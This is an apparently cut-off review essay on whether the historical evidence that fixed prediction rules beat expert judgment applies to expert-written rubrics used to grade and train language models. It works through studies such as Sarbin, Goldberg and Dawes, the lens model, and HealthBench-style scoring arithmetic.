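# Outcome-fitted rules and expert-written rubrics as two kinds of mechanical judgment

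## What is a rule fitted to outcomes, and how does an expert-written rubric differ from one?

People who judge cases for a living, such as doctors, parole boards and admissions officers, have to turn many pieces of information into one verdict. They can do this in their heads, or they can follow a fixed rule that scores each piece of information, multiplies each score by a set weight, and adds up the results. Psychologists and sociologists have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and the fixed rules have usually matched or beaten the experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the studies on health and behavior and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average.

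In the last few years AI developers have begun using similar rules, called rubrics, to grade the output of language models (programs that produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) and to train the models to write better. Typically an expert lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item, and a computer adds up the points an answer earns. The good record of the older rules may not apply to rubrics, because many of those rules took their weights from recorded results, such as which parolees had gone back to prison, whereas rubrics usually take theirs from expert opinion.

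### Collecting information and combining it

Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, credit Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book put the debate at the center of applied psychology, with distinguishing between gathering information and combining it. Interviews, blood tests and prison files are ways of gathering information, and combining starts once the information is in. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that "clinical" and "statistical", the older names for the two sides of the debate, refer only to how the information is combined. A rule can therefore use only human impressions as its inputs and still count as a rule.

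In a holistic judgment, a person or a model considers everything together and gives an overall verdict. In a mechanical combination, a fixed rule turns separate scores into a verdict, so the same scores always give the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the mechanical category broadly to include statistical formulas, plain counts of favorable facts, actuarial tables and any other scheme with exactly reproducible results. Their definition does not require the rule to be fitted to data.

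Rating the relevant features and combining those ratings are worth treating as separate jobs, because people can be good at one and poor at the other. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a 1972 study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features that they thought relevant, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings did predict survival, though modestly. So the pathologists had seen something useful in the slides but lost it when they combined what they saw into an overall rating. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts a similar case from Meehl's book. Skilled readers of interview records rated several fairly complex factors, and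 a crude index of those ratings correlated .52 with the clients' progress in a new group of cases (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The same readers' overall predictions did no better than chance.

But Einhorn's formula also drew partly on survival records, unlike the pathologists' overall ratings. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether the formula's advantage came from the adding up or from the survival data.

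The line between gathering and combining also blurs in places. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an expert's impression of the whole pattern is one more input for the formula, or whether the expert has already done the combining. The same question arises for any AI rubric item like "explains the risk clearly", because a grader who applies it is making a small holistic judgment.

### Four choices behind any rule

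Whoever builds a rule has to decide who picks the items (the separate lines that each get a score), who scores them, and who sets the weights. It also matters whether there is an outcome criterion, meaning a recorded result, such as survival or reoffending, that someone can check the verdicts against. Psychologists usually just say "criterion", but AI researchers use that word for a line of a rubric, so this report uses the full phrase.

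The textbook example of an outcome-fitted rule is a regression formula, a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to bring it as close as possible to a set of recorded results. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which Sarbin predicted the grades of college freshmen from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The formula was outcome-fitted, or "actuarial" in the older vocabulary, because its weights came from an earlier group of students whose grades Sarbin already had.

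In 1928 the sociologist Burgess predicted success on parole without fitted weights. He took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, such as age and number of previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. According to Grove and Meehl, experts judged which facts were favorable, and nobody tried to find the best weights. Every fact counted equally, which is called using unit weights. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock looks even more like a modern rubric. It had 30 items, some as interpretive as whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and Wittman assigned the weights by judgment, based on the importance that earlier studies had given each item.

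A model of the judge is a formula whose weights are estimated from an expert's judgments, not stated by the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients were from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he ran a regression to predict that psychologist's ratings instead of recorded results. The 11 resulting weights describe how the psychologist tended to use the scales. Goldberg thought the formula could judge better than the psychologist because a bored or tired psychologist rates the same profile differently from one day to the next, while the formula always gives it the same rating.

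| Rule | Who picks the items | Who scores them | Who sets the weights | Is there an outcome criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression formula (Sarbin) | Researchers | Tests and school records | Regression on earlier students' grades | Yes, freshman grades |
| Unit-weighted checklist (Burgess) | Experts | Facts about the parolee | Nobody; every item counts one | Yes, success or failure on parole |
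| Model of the judge (Goldberg) | Researchers | A personality questionnaire | Regression on the expert's own ratings | Not needed to build it; diagnoses available to test it |
| AI rubric | Experts, or models imitating them | A language model | Usually the designers, by opinion | Usually none |

The last column may matter most for AI. Recorded results can be used to set a rule's weights, as in Sarbin's formula, and to test whether a rule works, wherever its weights came from. Burgess did not need parole results to weight his 21 facts, but he had them, so he could compare his count with the predictions of prison psychiatrists. Goldberg proposed his method for settings with no recorded results, but to test it he had to pick a task with the diagnoses already on file. The older rules without fitted weights earned their reputation because people could check them against recorded results. AI rubrics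 usually lack both fitted weights and such a check.

Expert-written rubrics also leave the expert with more to do than outcome-fitted rules do. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that the human judge's only role in this kind of prediction should be to decide which variables to include. The expert who writes an AI rubric chooses the variables and usually sets the weights too.

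### An AI rubric at work

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics yield only a single overall score. Others yield a score on each of several dimensions, and the most finely divided consist of statements that an answer either satisfies or does not.

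HealthBench is of this yes-or-no type. OpenAI released it in May 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. It was built with the help of 262 physicians and contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different items (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). The physicians wrote items specifically for each conversation (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). A language model called the verifier, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then marks each answer yes or no on each item separately.

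The score is simple arithmetic. Let w stand for the points on an item, and let c be 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. With k items,

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (sum of the positive points).

Some items describe mistakes and carry negative points, which are not counted in the denominator. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of language models on questions about pancreatic cancer, the rubric designers may give an item up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational importance, or deduct up to 10 for misleading content.

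In an invented case, a user writes that an elderly parent's face drooped and speech slurred for ten minutes, says both have now cleared up, and asks whether this can wait until Monday.

| Item | Points | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 10 | Yes |
| Explains that symptoms that pass can still signal a stroke | 6 | Yes |
| Asks the user to note when the symptoms began | 5 | No |
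| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Advises giving aspirin before a doctor has seen the patient | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 6 + 3 − 8 = 11 points. The available positive points total 24, so the score is 11/24, or about 0.46.

A second answer explains the danger, asks about timing and uses plain language, but never tells the user to call anyone. It scores 14/24, or 0.58, and beats the first, which looks wrong. If the rubric's writer had put the aspirin mistake at −4 instead of −8, the first answer would have scored 15/24, or 0.63, and beaten the second. Someone with enough patient records could at least begin to estimate which penalty is right, but the rubric's writer has to decide.

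Scoring conventions also affect the result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sort items into four categories and assign the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns credit for avoiding a mistake. If we call the first item in the example essential, the next two important, plain language optional and the aspirin advice a pitfall, the first answer gets 2.0 out of 3.6, or 0.56. The score has changed by a tenth even though nobody has changed their opinion about what a good answer contains.

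An expert-written list does not guarantee that its items are combined mechanically, either. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the verifier reads all the items together and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This version keeps the list but has no fixed rule for combining the items, so the verdict is again a holistic judgment.

### Grading and training

To evaluate models with a rubric, a developer averages each model's scores over many questions and compares the averages. AI companies now report HealthBench results in model cards, the documents they publish with new models. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. Average scores ranged from 0.176 for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.627 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. The study used three verifiers, which ranked the models in nearly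 the same order, but the most lenient graded about 0.08 above the overall average and the strictest about 0.05 below it. The score in a model card therefore depends partly on which verifier is used.

Flathers and colleagues write that scores such as 0.627 measure adherence to the rubric and are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

The same score can serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Medical questions usually have no such check, so developers use a rubric score instead. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, the model writes 16 answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and training favors the answers that scored higher than the rest of their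 group.

Because the comparison stays within the group, a graded score has an advantage over a plain pass or fail. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work this out for a widely used training algorithm. It gives each answer the value

(score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

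If every answer in a group gets the same score, the question contributes nothing to training. A model that succeeds on a hard question one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight times if it writes eight answers. A graded score can still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. When Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, a score that mixed a rubric with automatic measures of search quality told answers apart in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail score. This kind of training pushes a model toward whatever raises the score, which is a risk when the score is only an opinion about quality.

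### Why the outcome is usually missing

Some outcomes take years to observe, like the survival times in Einhorn's study, and a developer who wants to train a model this month cannot wait for them. Others take a lot of work to collect, since someone has to follow each case and record what happened. People can also dispute what the outcome is. In the parole research that Dawes and colleagues review, "failure" within a year included a new crime, absconding and a technical violation of the parole terms, and recorded offenses are a small minority of those that parolees commit. In Wittman's study, a staff meeting decided which patients had improved, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists' own predictions look better than they were.

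Some outcomes are rarely or never observed. In Goldberg's example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention center only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. HealthBench's conversations are synthetic, so there are no real patients whose outcomes could show whether the advice helped.

Developers can check a rubric against expert grades instead of outcomes. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 examples and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted items. Before training, they checked the rubric's scores against expert grades they had held back. This is a sensible precaution, but it tests agreement with experts, whose judgments the older formulas often beat.

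The older rules differed from the experts in several ways at once. They combined item scores mechanically, many of them had weights fitted to outcomes, and researchers could check the results. Whether AI rubrics should have the same advantage depends on which of the four choices produced it and whether rubrics share that choice. If the gain came from adding up separate scores by a fixed rule, rubrics should have it too, at least when a computer does the adding. If it came from fitted weights, there is no reason to expect it from most rubrics. If it came mostly from the experts' choice of items, the quality of a rubric depends heavily on how well physicians and other rubric writers choose items, and on whether a verifier can score "explains the risk clearly" as reliably as a prison file records a parolee's age.

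## What was compared when formulas beat experts?

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed between 16 and 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinicians or better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from a severe mental illness. Meehl thought this range was too narrow to support a general law.

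In a passage that Pollock excerpts, Meehl also counted how the weights were set in studies whose formulas combined several variables. Seven studies used weights fitted by efficient statistical methods. The other eight used weights assigned by judgment or by another suboptimal method. So about half of these formulas, in the book that made the case for "statistical" prediction, were not fully outcome-fitted.

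Some of the fitted formulas also had an unfair advantage because researchers tested them on the same people whose results they had used to set the weights. A formula predicts better for those people than for others because its weights partly reflect their quirks. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means testing the formula on a new group.

Two early rules without fitted weights did well. Burgess's count of favorable facts was right in 76% of its predictions of success on parole, a little behind the two prison psychiatrists at 85% and 80%. It was right in 69% of its predictions of failure, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everybody. Wittman's 30-item scale beat the psychiatric staff by a much larger margin. Grove and Meehl reproduce the hit rates for 343 patients in five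 categories of recovery, which average about 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff over all the patients.

### One comparison from start to finish

Sarbin's study of college grades used a properly cross-validated formula. The cases were 162 freshmen, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college at the University of Minnesota in the fall of 1939. The outcome was each student's grade average at the end of the first quarter.

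A clerk put each student's high school class rank and aptitude test score into the equation, whose weights came from an earlier group, and wrote down the result.

The experts were five counselors, four of them with doctorates. Each student got a prediction from one counselor on an eight-point scale. The counselors had both of the clerk's numbers. They also had a preliminary interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, more aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form on which the student had described details like siblings, hobbies and the magazines at home. Then they interviewed the student themselves.

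For the women, the formula's predictions correlated .70 with actual grades and the counselors' predictions .69. For the men, the figures were .45 and .35. In 1954 Meehl saw no statistically significant difference between the two methods. In 1996 Grove and Meehl described the gap for men as significant and equal to 8% of the variance in grades (.45² − .35² = .08). With 73 men, each correlation has a standard error of about .1, so the 1954 reading looks safer.

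Even a tie counts against the counselors, who had spent far more effort than the clerk. Grove and Meehl count ties in favor of formulas because formulas usually cost less. That argument doesn't transfer easily to AI rubrics, since a verifier that marks twenty items separately usually costs more to run than one that gives a single overall verdict.

### The 136 studies

This report opened with the average advantage of about 10% that Grove, Zald and colleagues found for mechanical methods. They published their full analysis in 2000, four years after Grove and Meehl described its method and main count. It covered 136 studies published in English since the 1920s, which contained 617 separate comparisons. Each study involved predicting something about health or human behavior and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. The people making the predictions ranged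 from those with no experience to medical subspecialists.

To keep studies with many comparisons from dominating, the researchers used the median difference within each study as its result. They counted a study as favoring one side if that difference was at least .1 on a common scale, which is roughly the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of .50 and .57.

By this standard, the mechanical method did better in 64 studies (47%), the experts did better in 8 (6%), and 64 (47%) were ties. The 2000 paper gives ranges because the results depended on the analysis. Mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. About half the studies were ties whichever analysis was used.

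The eight studies that favored the experts had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to sampling error and to the extra information the experts often had. They may be right, but eight scattered studies are too few to show whether experts have a real advantage in some narrow area.

We can learn much less than we would like from the count about rules that people wrote, because Grove and Meehl put every kind of fixed rule into the mechanical category. They report that weighted linear formulas such as regression did best and that simple schemes, such as unweighted sums of raw scores, did less well. But they don't report how many of the 136 studies used each kind of rule, or how many of the rules had been cross-validated. The median makes the kinds harder to separate, because a study that tested both a regression formula and a simple sum against experts contributes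 only one number.

Unit weights, as defined here, are applied after the items are on a common scale, so the poor performance of raw sums is also not quite evidence against them. If an aptitude test runs from 200 to 800 and a grade average from 0 to 4, adding the raw numbers gives the test nearly all the influence.

Dawes and colleagues list Meehl's two rules for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula should work from the same data, and the formula should not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Researchers could meet the second rule by cross-validating, using a very large sample, or using unit weights, which are not fitted to the cases. Dawes and colleagues say that most researchers followed the second rule, which is some reassurance about overfitting, but they give no count.

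Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled the research again for counseling psychologists. In their most stringent set of studies, with 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinical ones. The advantage varied with what was being predicted, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available to the clinicians and the formulas. Because the 13% figure is an average over several types of formula, we can't infer from it how well an expert-written formula would do.

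### Counting the kinds of rule in hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) lists the type of rule in every sample, so the types can be counted for hiring and admissions. It pools 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a rule predicted the same result for workers or students. The rule never used information that the experts lacked.

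Fourteen of the 25 samples used multiple regression, one of them alongside models of the judges. Another used a discriminant function, a method closely related to regression that sorts people into groups. Eight used unit weights. Of the remaining two, one used a composite score and the other a sum with unequal weights.

| What was predicted | Samples | With unit weights | Experts | Rule, as fitted | Rule, expected on new cases |
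|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 5 | .28 | .47 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 1 | .36 | .50 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0 | .48 | .59 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0 | .46 | .48 | .46 |

The last three columns show average correlations with the outcome criterion. The last column corrects for overfitting, and the correction can be large. In one study, researchers fitted a regression on interviews, tests and work exercises to 35 people and got a correlation of .82 with potential for advancement, which is too high to expect in another 35 people. After the correction, the rules no longer predict advancement or the other academic results better than the experts do, but the experts don't outperform the rules on either.

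Kuncel and colleagues emphasize a middle estimate, in which the rules' predictions correlate .44 with job performance and the experts' correlate .28. Their often repeated claim that mechanical combination improves prediction by more than 50% comes from this estimate. They consider the strictest correction too pessimistic because organizations can refine their weights as data accumulate. Under that correction, the improvement is still about 43%.

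The job training row has the same figure in both columns because both samples used unit weights, which needed no correction. The unit-weighted rule beat the experts in all eight samples that used one, by .07 to .17. Most of these rules averaged scores from tests and from assessment centers, where trained staff rate applicants on simulated work tasks. This is quite close to a rubric, since people score the parts and arithmetic combines the scores.

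Five of the eight samples come from unpublished data or Kuncel's master's thesis, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap. But the gap always goes in the same direction, and nobody fitted these weights to any data.

Kuncel and colleagues even recommend that small organizations without enough data let experts set the weights, preferably averaging several experts. They expect such a rule to outperform the experts' overall judgment. Neumann et al. (2021) likewise count a rule as mechanical whether its weights come from regression, earlier meta-analyses or subject matter experts. So by the field's definition, a HealthBench rubric is a mechanical rule.

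The evidence doesn't cover the whole definition, though. None of the 25 samples is clearly labeled as using weights that experts chose. The closest is the sum with unequal weights, from a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, but Kuncel and colleagues don't record who set those weights. It is also the only sample in which the experts predicted better, with a correlation of .74 for faculty ratings and .54 for the rule. One sample of 38 people can't settle whether expert-set weights work, but this meta-analysis is poor support for them.

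### Did the experts have everything they needed?

The experts in these studies usually had more information than the formulas, contrary to the complaint that they were denied information they normally use. Grove and Meehl report that in most of their studies the experts had all the formula's data and more, and that the formula never had more than the experts. Dawes and colleagues looked for a study in which the experts had only part of the formula's data and found none.

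Some exceptions in medicine show where the complaint has merit. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system that used only a fixed set of measurements. In another 1989 study, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula.

Dawes and colleagues reply that such a result doesn't show that doctors are better at combining information, since they may have had more of it. If a doctor notices something useful at the bedside, the doctor can rate it and the formula can include the rating. The next version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, did predict survival in intensive care better than clinical judgment.

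This seems right about combining information. But by the same account, a rule can lose to an expert when it leaves out something important, and somebody has to notice the omission. An AI rubric has the same problem when an answer contains a serious error that no item mentions.

Experts could also be shown the formula's prediction and asked to improve on it. Melton tried something like this with 14 counselors who predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. When the counselors knew the formula's prediction, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, although the difference was only borderline significant. The poor predictors among them did improve, to the level of the good ones.

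In a later version that used baseball, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen told people, correctly, that a simple rule about team standings would pick the winner of the Most Valuable Player award 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both did worse than the rule, and the knowledgeable group did worst, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

Researchers have split expert judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition, and random noise. According to Dawes and colleagues, only the first part is related to later outcomes, and Kuncel and colleagues similarly report that the consistent remainder adds little or nothing. Experts may well have good hunches, but they also act on bad ones, which would explain why their extra insight doesn't help more.

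### Did the tasks resemble real work?

Goldberg's psychologists judged patients from 11 test scores on paper, whereas psychologists normally meet their patients. Clinicians in practice can also decline to decide, or order another test. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which the clinicians could skip cases but the formula could not, since the clinicians might have skipped the hard ones. That is fair to the formula, but it leaves out the option to decline a case, which sensible professionals use.

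It helps that some comparisons used real decisions. The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' samples knew the jobs and organizations involved. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which the experts' opinions decided actual cases.

Between October 1977 and May 1978, parole interviewers there saw 1,035 prisoners. They could read earlier reports by the prison staff and a case analyst, and they rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. The parole board then decided 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Within a year, about a quarter of those released had "failed". The interviewers' ratings were practically unrelated to who failed, and the largest correlation was .06. A formula based on the type of offense, the number of convictions and the number of recent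 violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22 with failure.

The interviewers had some success predicting how serious a new crime would be. Among parolees convicted of a new crime, the interviewers' ratings of assault potential correlated .27 with its seriousness, compared with .45 for a yes-or-no record of past heroin use.

The study followed only people who got parole. A defender of the interviewers could argue that they may have been excellent at spotting the worst risks, who stayed in prison and so never had the chance to fail. Dawes and colleagues concede that this is possible, but object that critics need a new explanation of this kind for every study and have no data to support any of them.

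I find this reply more convincing about the overall pattern than about any single case. Researchers have compared experts and formulas in banking, medicine, hiring and education, and it would be a strange coincidence if a different flaw had hidden the experts' skill each time. The reply doesn't settle what happened in Pennsylvania, where a simpler point helps more. The board released 84.7% of the prisoners whose cases it decided, so the interviewers still had plenty of people to tell apart but were unable to do so.

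### Were the outcomes themselves just more judgments?

The most serious worry about these studies, at least for anyone who wants to apply them to AI, is that some of the outcomes were themselves human judgments. Sarbin's formula predicted grades, which professors give, and much of the hiring research uses supervisors' ratings as the outcome. In such cases, a formula that beats the experts may only be better at guessing what other people will think.

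Dawes and colleagues accept the point about grades, writing that a grade average is objective only in that it averages many subjective judgments. Kuncel and colleagues treat the problem as noise. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which lowers the correlations for both the experts and the formula. In their example, the ratings have a reliability of .60, where 1 would mean no random error. Observed correlations of .25 for the experts and .30 for the formula then correspond to true ones of about .32 and .39, so correcting for noise widens the formula's lead.

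That correction works if the errors are random, but it can't remove a bias the supervisors share, such as a liking for confident talkers. The assessors might have the same bias, which would make their predictions look more accurate than they are. But a regression formula could also learn it, since its weights are fitted to the biased ratings. The size of the formula's lead is then weak evidence of whether the formula or the assessors would have picked the better workers.

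Some studies in this literature used objective outcomes. In a 1976 study by Libby, loan officers looked at financial information on 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical method. In Einhorn's study of pathologists, the outcome was how long patients with Hodgkin's disease lived. The formulas did better in these cases too, so subjective outcomes cannot explain all of their success.

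Even the soft outcomes drew on evidence that appeared after the prediction, which most checks on AI rubrics do not. A supervisor who rates a worker has usually watched that worker do the job, and a professor who grades a freshman has read coursework that did not exist when the counselor made the prediction. By contrast, a physician who grades a chatbot's answer sees the same text as the verifier and does not learn what the patient did next.

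## Can a rule that was never fitted to outcomes still beat experts?

In Kuncel and colleagues' review of hiring and admissions, unit-weighted rules beat the experts in all eight samples that used them, although nobody had fitted the weights to data. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compared several crude ways of setting weights with human judges on five data sets, and on average each did at least as well as the judges.

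Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights make it predict the outcome as closely as possible, as regression weights do, and "improper" otherwise. He didn't mean "improper" as a criticism. Most AI rubrics are improper in this sense, since their points come from somebody's opinion.

### Crude ways to set weights

Unit weights are the simplest improper weights. Dawes reports that a physician asked him whether one of his rules could predict how well the physician got along with his wife. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. At the University of Oregon, 27 people then kept count of both and rated how happy they were as a couple. The difference between the counts correlated .40 with the ratings, though neither count alone was a statistically significant predictor.

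Random weights are even cruder. Dawes and Corrigan first decided whether a higher value on each item should count for or against. They then drew the size of every weight at random, repeating the draw 10,000 times for each data set. Such a rule reflects a choice of items and their directions, but no opinion about which items matter most.

A model of the judge, like the ones Goldberg built, gets its weights from a regression that predicts the expert's own ratings. Developers do something similar when they estimate rubric weights from people's preferences between AI answers.

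The table gives Dawes's results as correlations with the outcome. The figures for judges, their models and random weights are averages. The last column shows how well regression weights fitted to one group of cases predicted the outcome in another.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
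| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| "Worth" of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The first row, which uses Goldberg's data, is the only one in which regression clearly beats equal weights.

For the two rows on grades, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois using ten measures, including test scores, college grades and personality ratings by other students. Eighty of the judges were at Illinois and 41 at Oregon. None of them made admissions decisions for a living, so these rows provide little evidence about experts.

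The judge in the fourth row was the admissions committee of Oregon's psychology department, and the outcome was how the faculty rated 111 students some years later. The committee's figure of .19 is based on only 23 of those students, because the committee's rating scale had changed from year to year. With so few students, the gap between .19 and .25 could easily be due to chance.

In an artificial task, six people learned to judge the "worth" of ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated from size, shape and shade. The calculation multiplied these features instead of adding them, yet an equally weighted sum still correlated .97 with the correct values.

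The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, and equal weights beat the models in every row. Random weights did about as well as the models, except for the ellipses, where the models won comfortably. A model of a judge and a random rule are equally consistent, so the models should have beaten random weights comfortably everywhere if the judges had known which items deserved more weight. This evidence suggests that the judges mostly knew whether each item pointed to a higher or lower outcome. Dawes explains that accuracy has a flat maximum, so many different weights predict almost equally well. The next section explains why.

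Rubric writers usually state the weights themselves, a method the table doesn't cover. The ellipse experiment offers a little evidence on this, because the researchers also asked the judges how much weight they gave to size, shape and color. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a rule built from the stated weights correlated .89 with true worth, the same as the models of the judges. Armstrong also describes a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart that tried seven ways of getting weights from experts, such as dividing 100 points among the items. All seven reproduced the experts' decisions about equally well.

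So it probably matters little whether physicians write down their points or a regression infers them. But the ellipse judges had practiced on 180 ellipses a day for 11 days and seen the correct answer after every one, and people who write rubrics for chatbots don't get that kind of training.

### Why a formula can outdo the person it copies

It seems odd that a formula could copy a psychologist's ratings, with no other source of information, and then diagnose better than the psychologist. Goldberg explains it with an equation from the lens model, a framework that psychologists developed from the work of Egon Brunswik. The model treats the judge's verdict and the real outcome as two things that depend on the same items. One regression finds the weighted sum of the items that best predicts the outcome, and another finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the judge's verdicts. The judge's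 accuracy is then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

where

- r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcome.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these items.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. Researchers usually call it consistency.
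- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the judge's weights produce the same ranking of cases, with the same spacing, as the best weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

Averaged over Goldberg's 29 psychologists, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The first part of the equation is .68 × .46 × .77 = .24, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64 = .05. Their sum, .29, is the typical psychologist's accuracy, which differs from the .28 in the table only because of rounding.

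When the model replaces the psychologist, Rₛ becomes 1, because a formula follows its own weights perfectly, and the second part of the equation drops out. This leaves G·Rₑ = .68 × .46 = .31. Consistency raises the first part from .24 to .31, but the formula loses the .05 that came from whatever the psychologist saw beyond the weighted sum. The net gain is about .03.

In this example, perfect consistency adds only .03 to accuracy. Fitting the weights to the diagnoses would bring G to 1 and add another .15, raising accuracy to .46.

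Rₛ is also not quite a measure of consistency. A psychologist who consistently followed a complicated rule, such as ignoring one scale whenever another is high, would still have a low Rₛ. The low value of C suggests that Goldberg's psychologists had few complicated rules that worked, but they may have had some. In one of his seven groups of patients, C was .19 and the typical psychologist beat the model by .07.

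Averaging several judges also reduces noise. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, the averages correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at .33. A formula therefore has less advantage over a panel than over one person, and the same may be true when a developer averages several overall verdicts from a language model.

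### How large is the gain?

Later reviews have found that models of judges usually beat the judges by a modest margin. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that the method improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Armstrong found 11 studies that compared the two, and the models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two.

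*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks.) The judges' accuracy averaged .55, and that of the models of those judges averaged .64. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, though, and most of the judges were novices. The models were more accurate than the novices by .11, but more accurate than the experts by .01 in the 27 tasks that had expert judges.

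These figures also come from the equation rather than from testing the models on new cases, which Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge is the only real test.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out tasks that gave the judges feedback, because people who make real decisions rarely get any. The models did better than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of .07. Again novices gained more (.12) than experts (.03), and the margin of error for experts easily includes zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the average gain to .23 in a slightly smaller set of tasks, where experts gained more than novices. But a clinic that replaces a doctor with a formula would still have imperfect measurements, so the uncorrected figures better indicate the gain it would see.

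The four reviews share many of their studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. The gain for experts is also small, at .01 to .03. If copying experts were the only way to build a rule without outcomes, the case for such rules would be weak. But in Dawes's table, equal weights gained far more than models of the judges did, and a recent study shows where much of that larger gain comes from.

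*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used old records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests and simulated work. They scored each candidate on seven dimensions, such as communication and leadership, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs.

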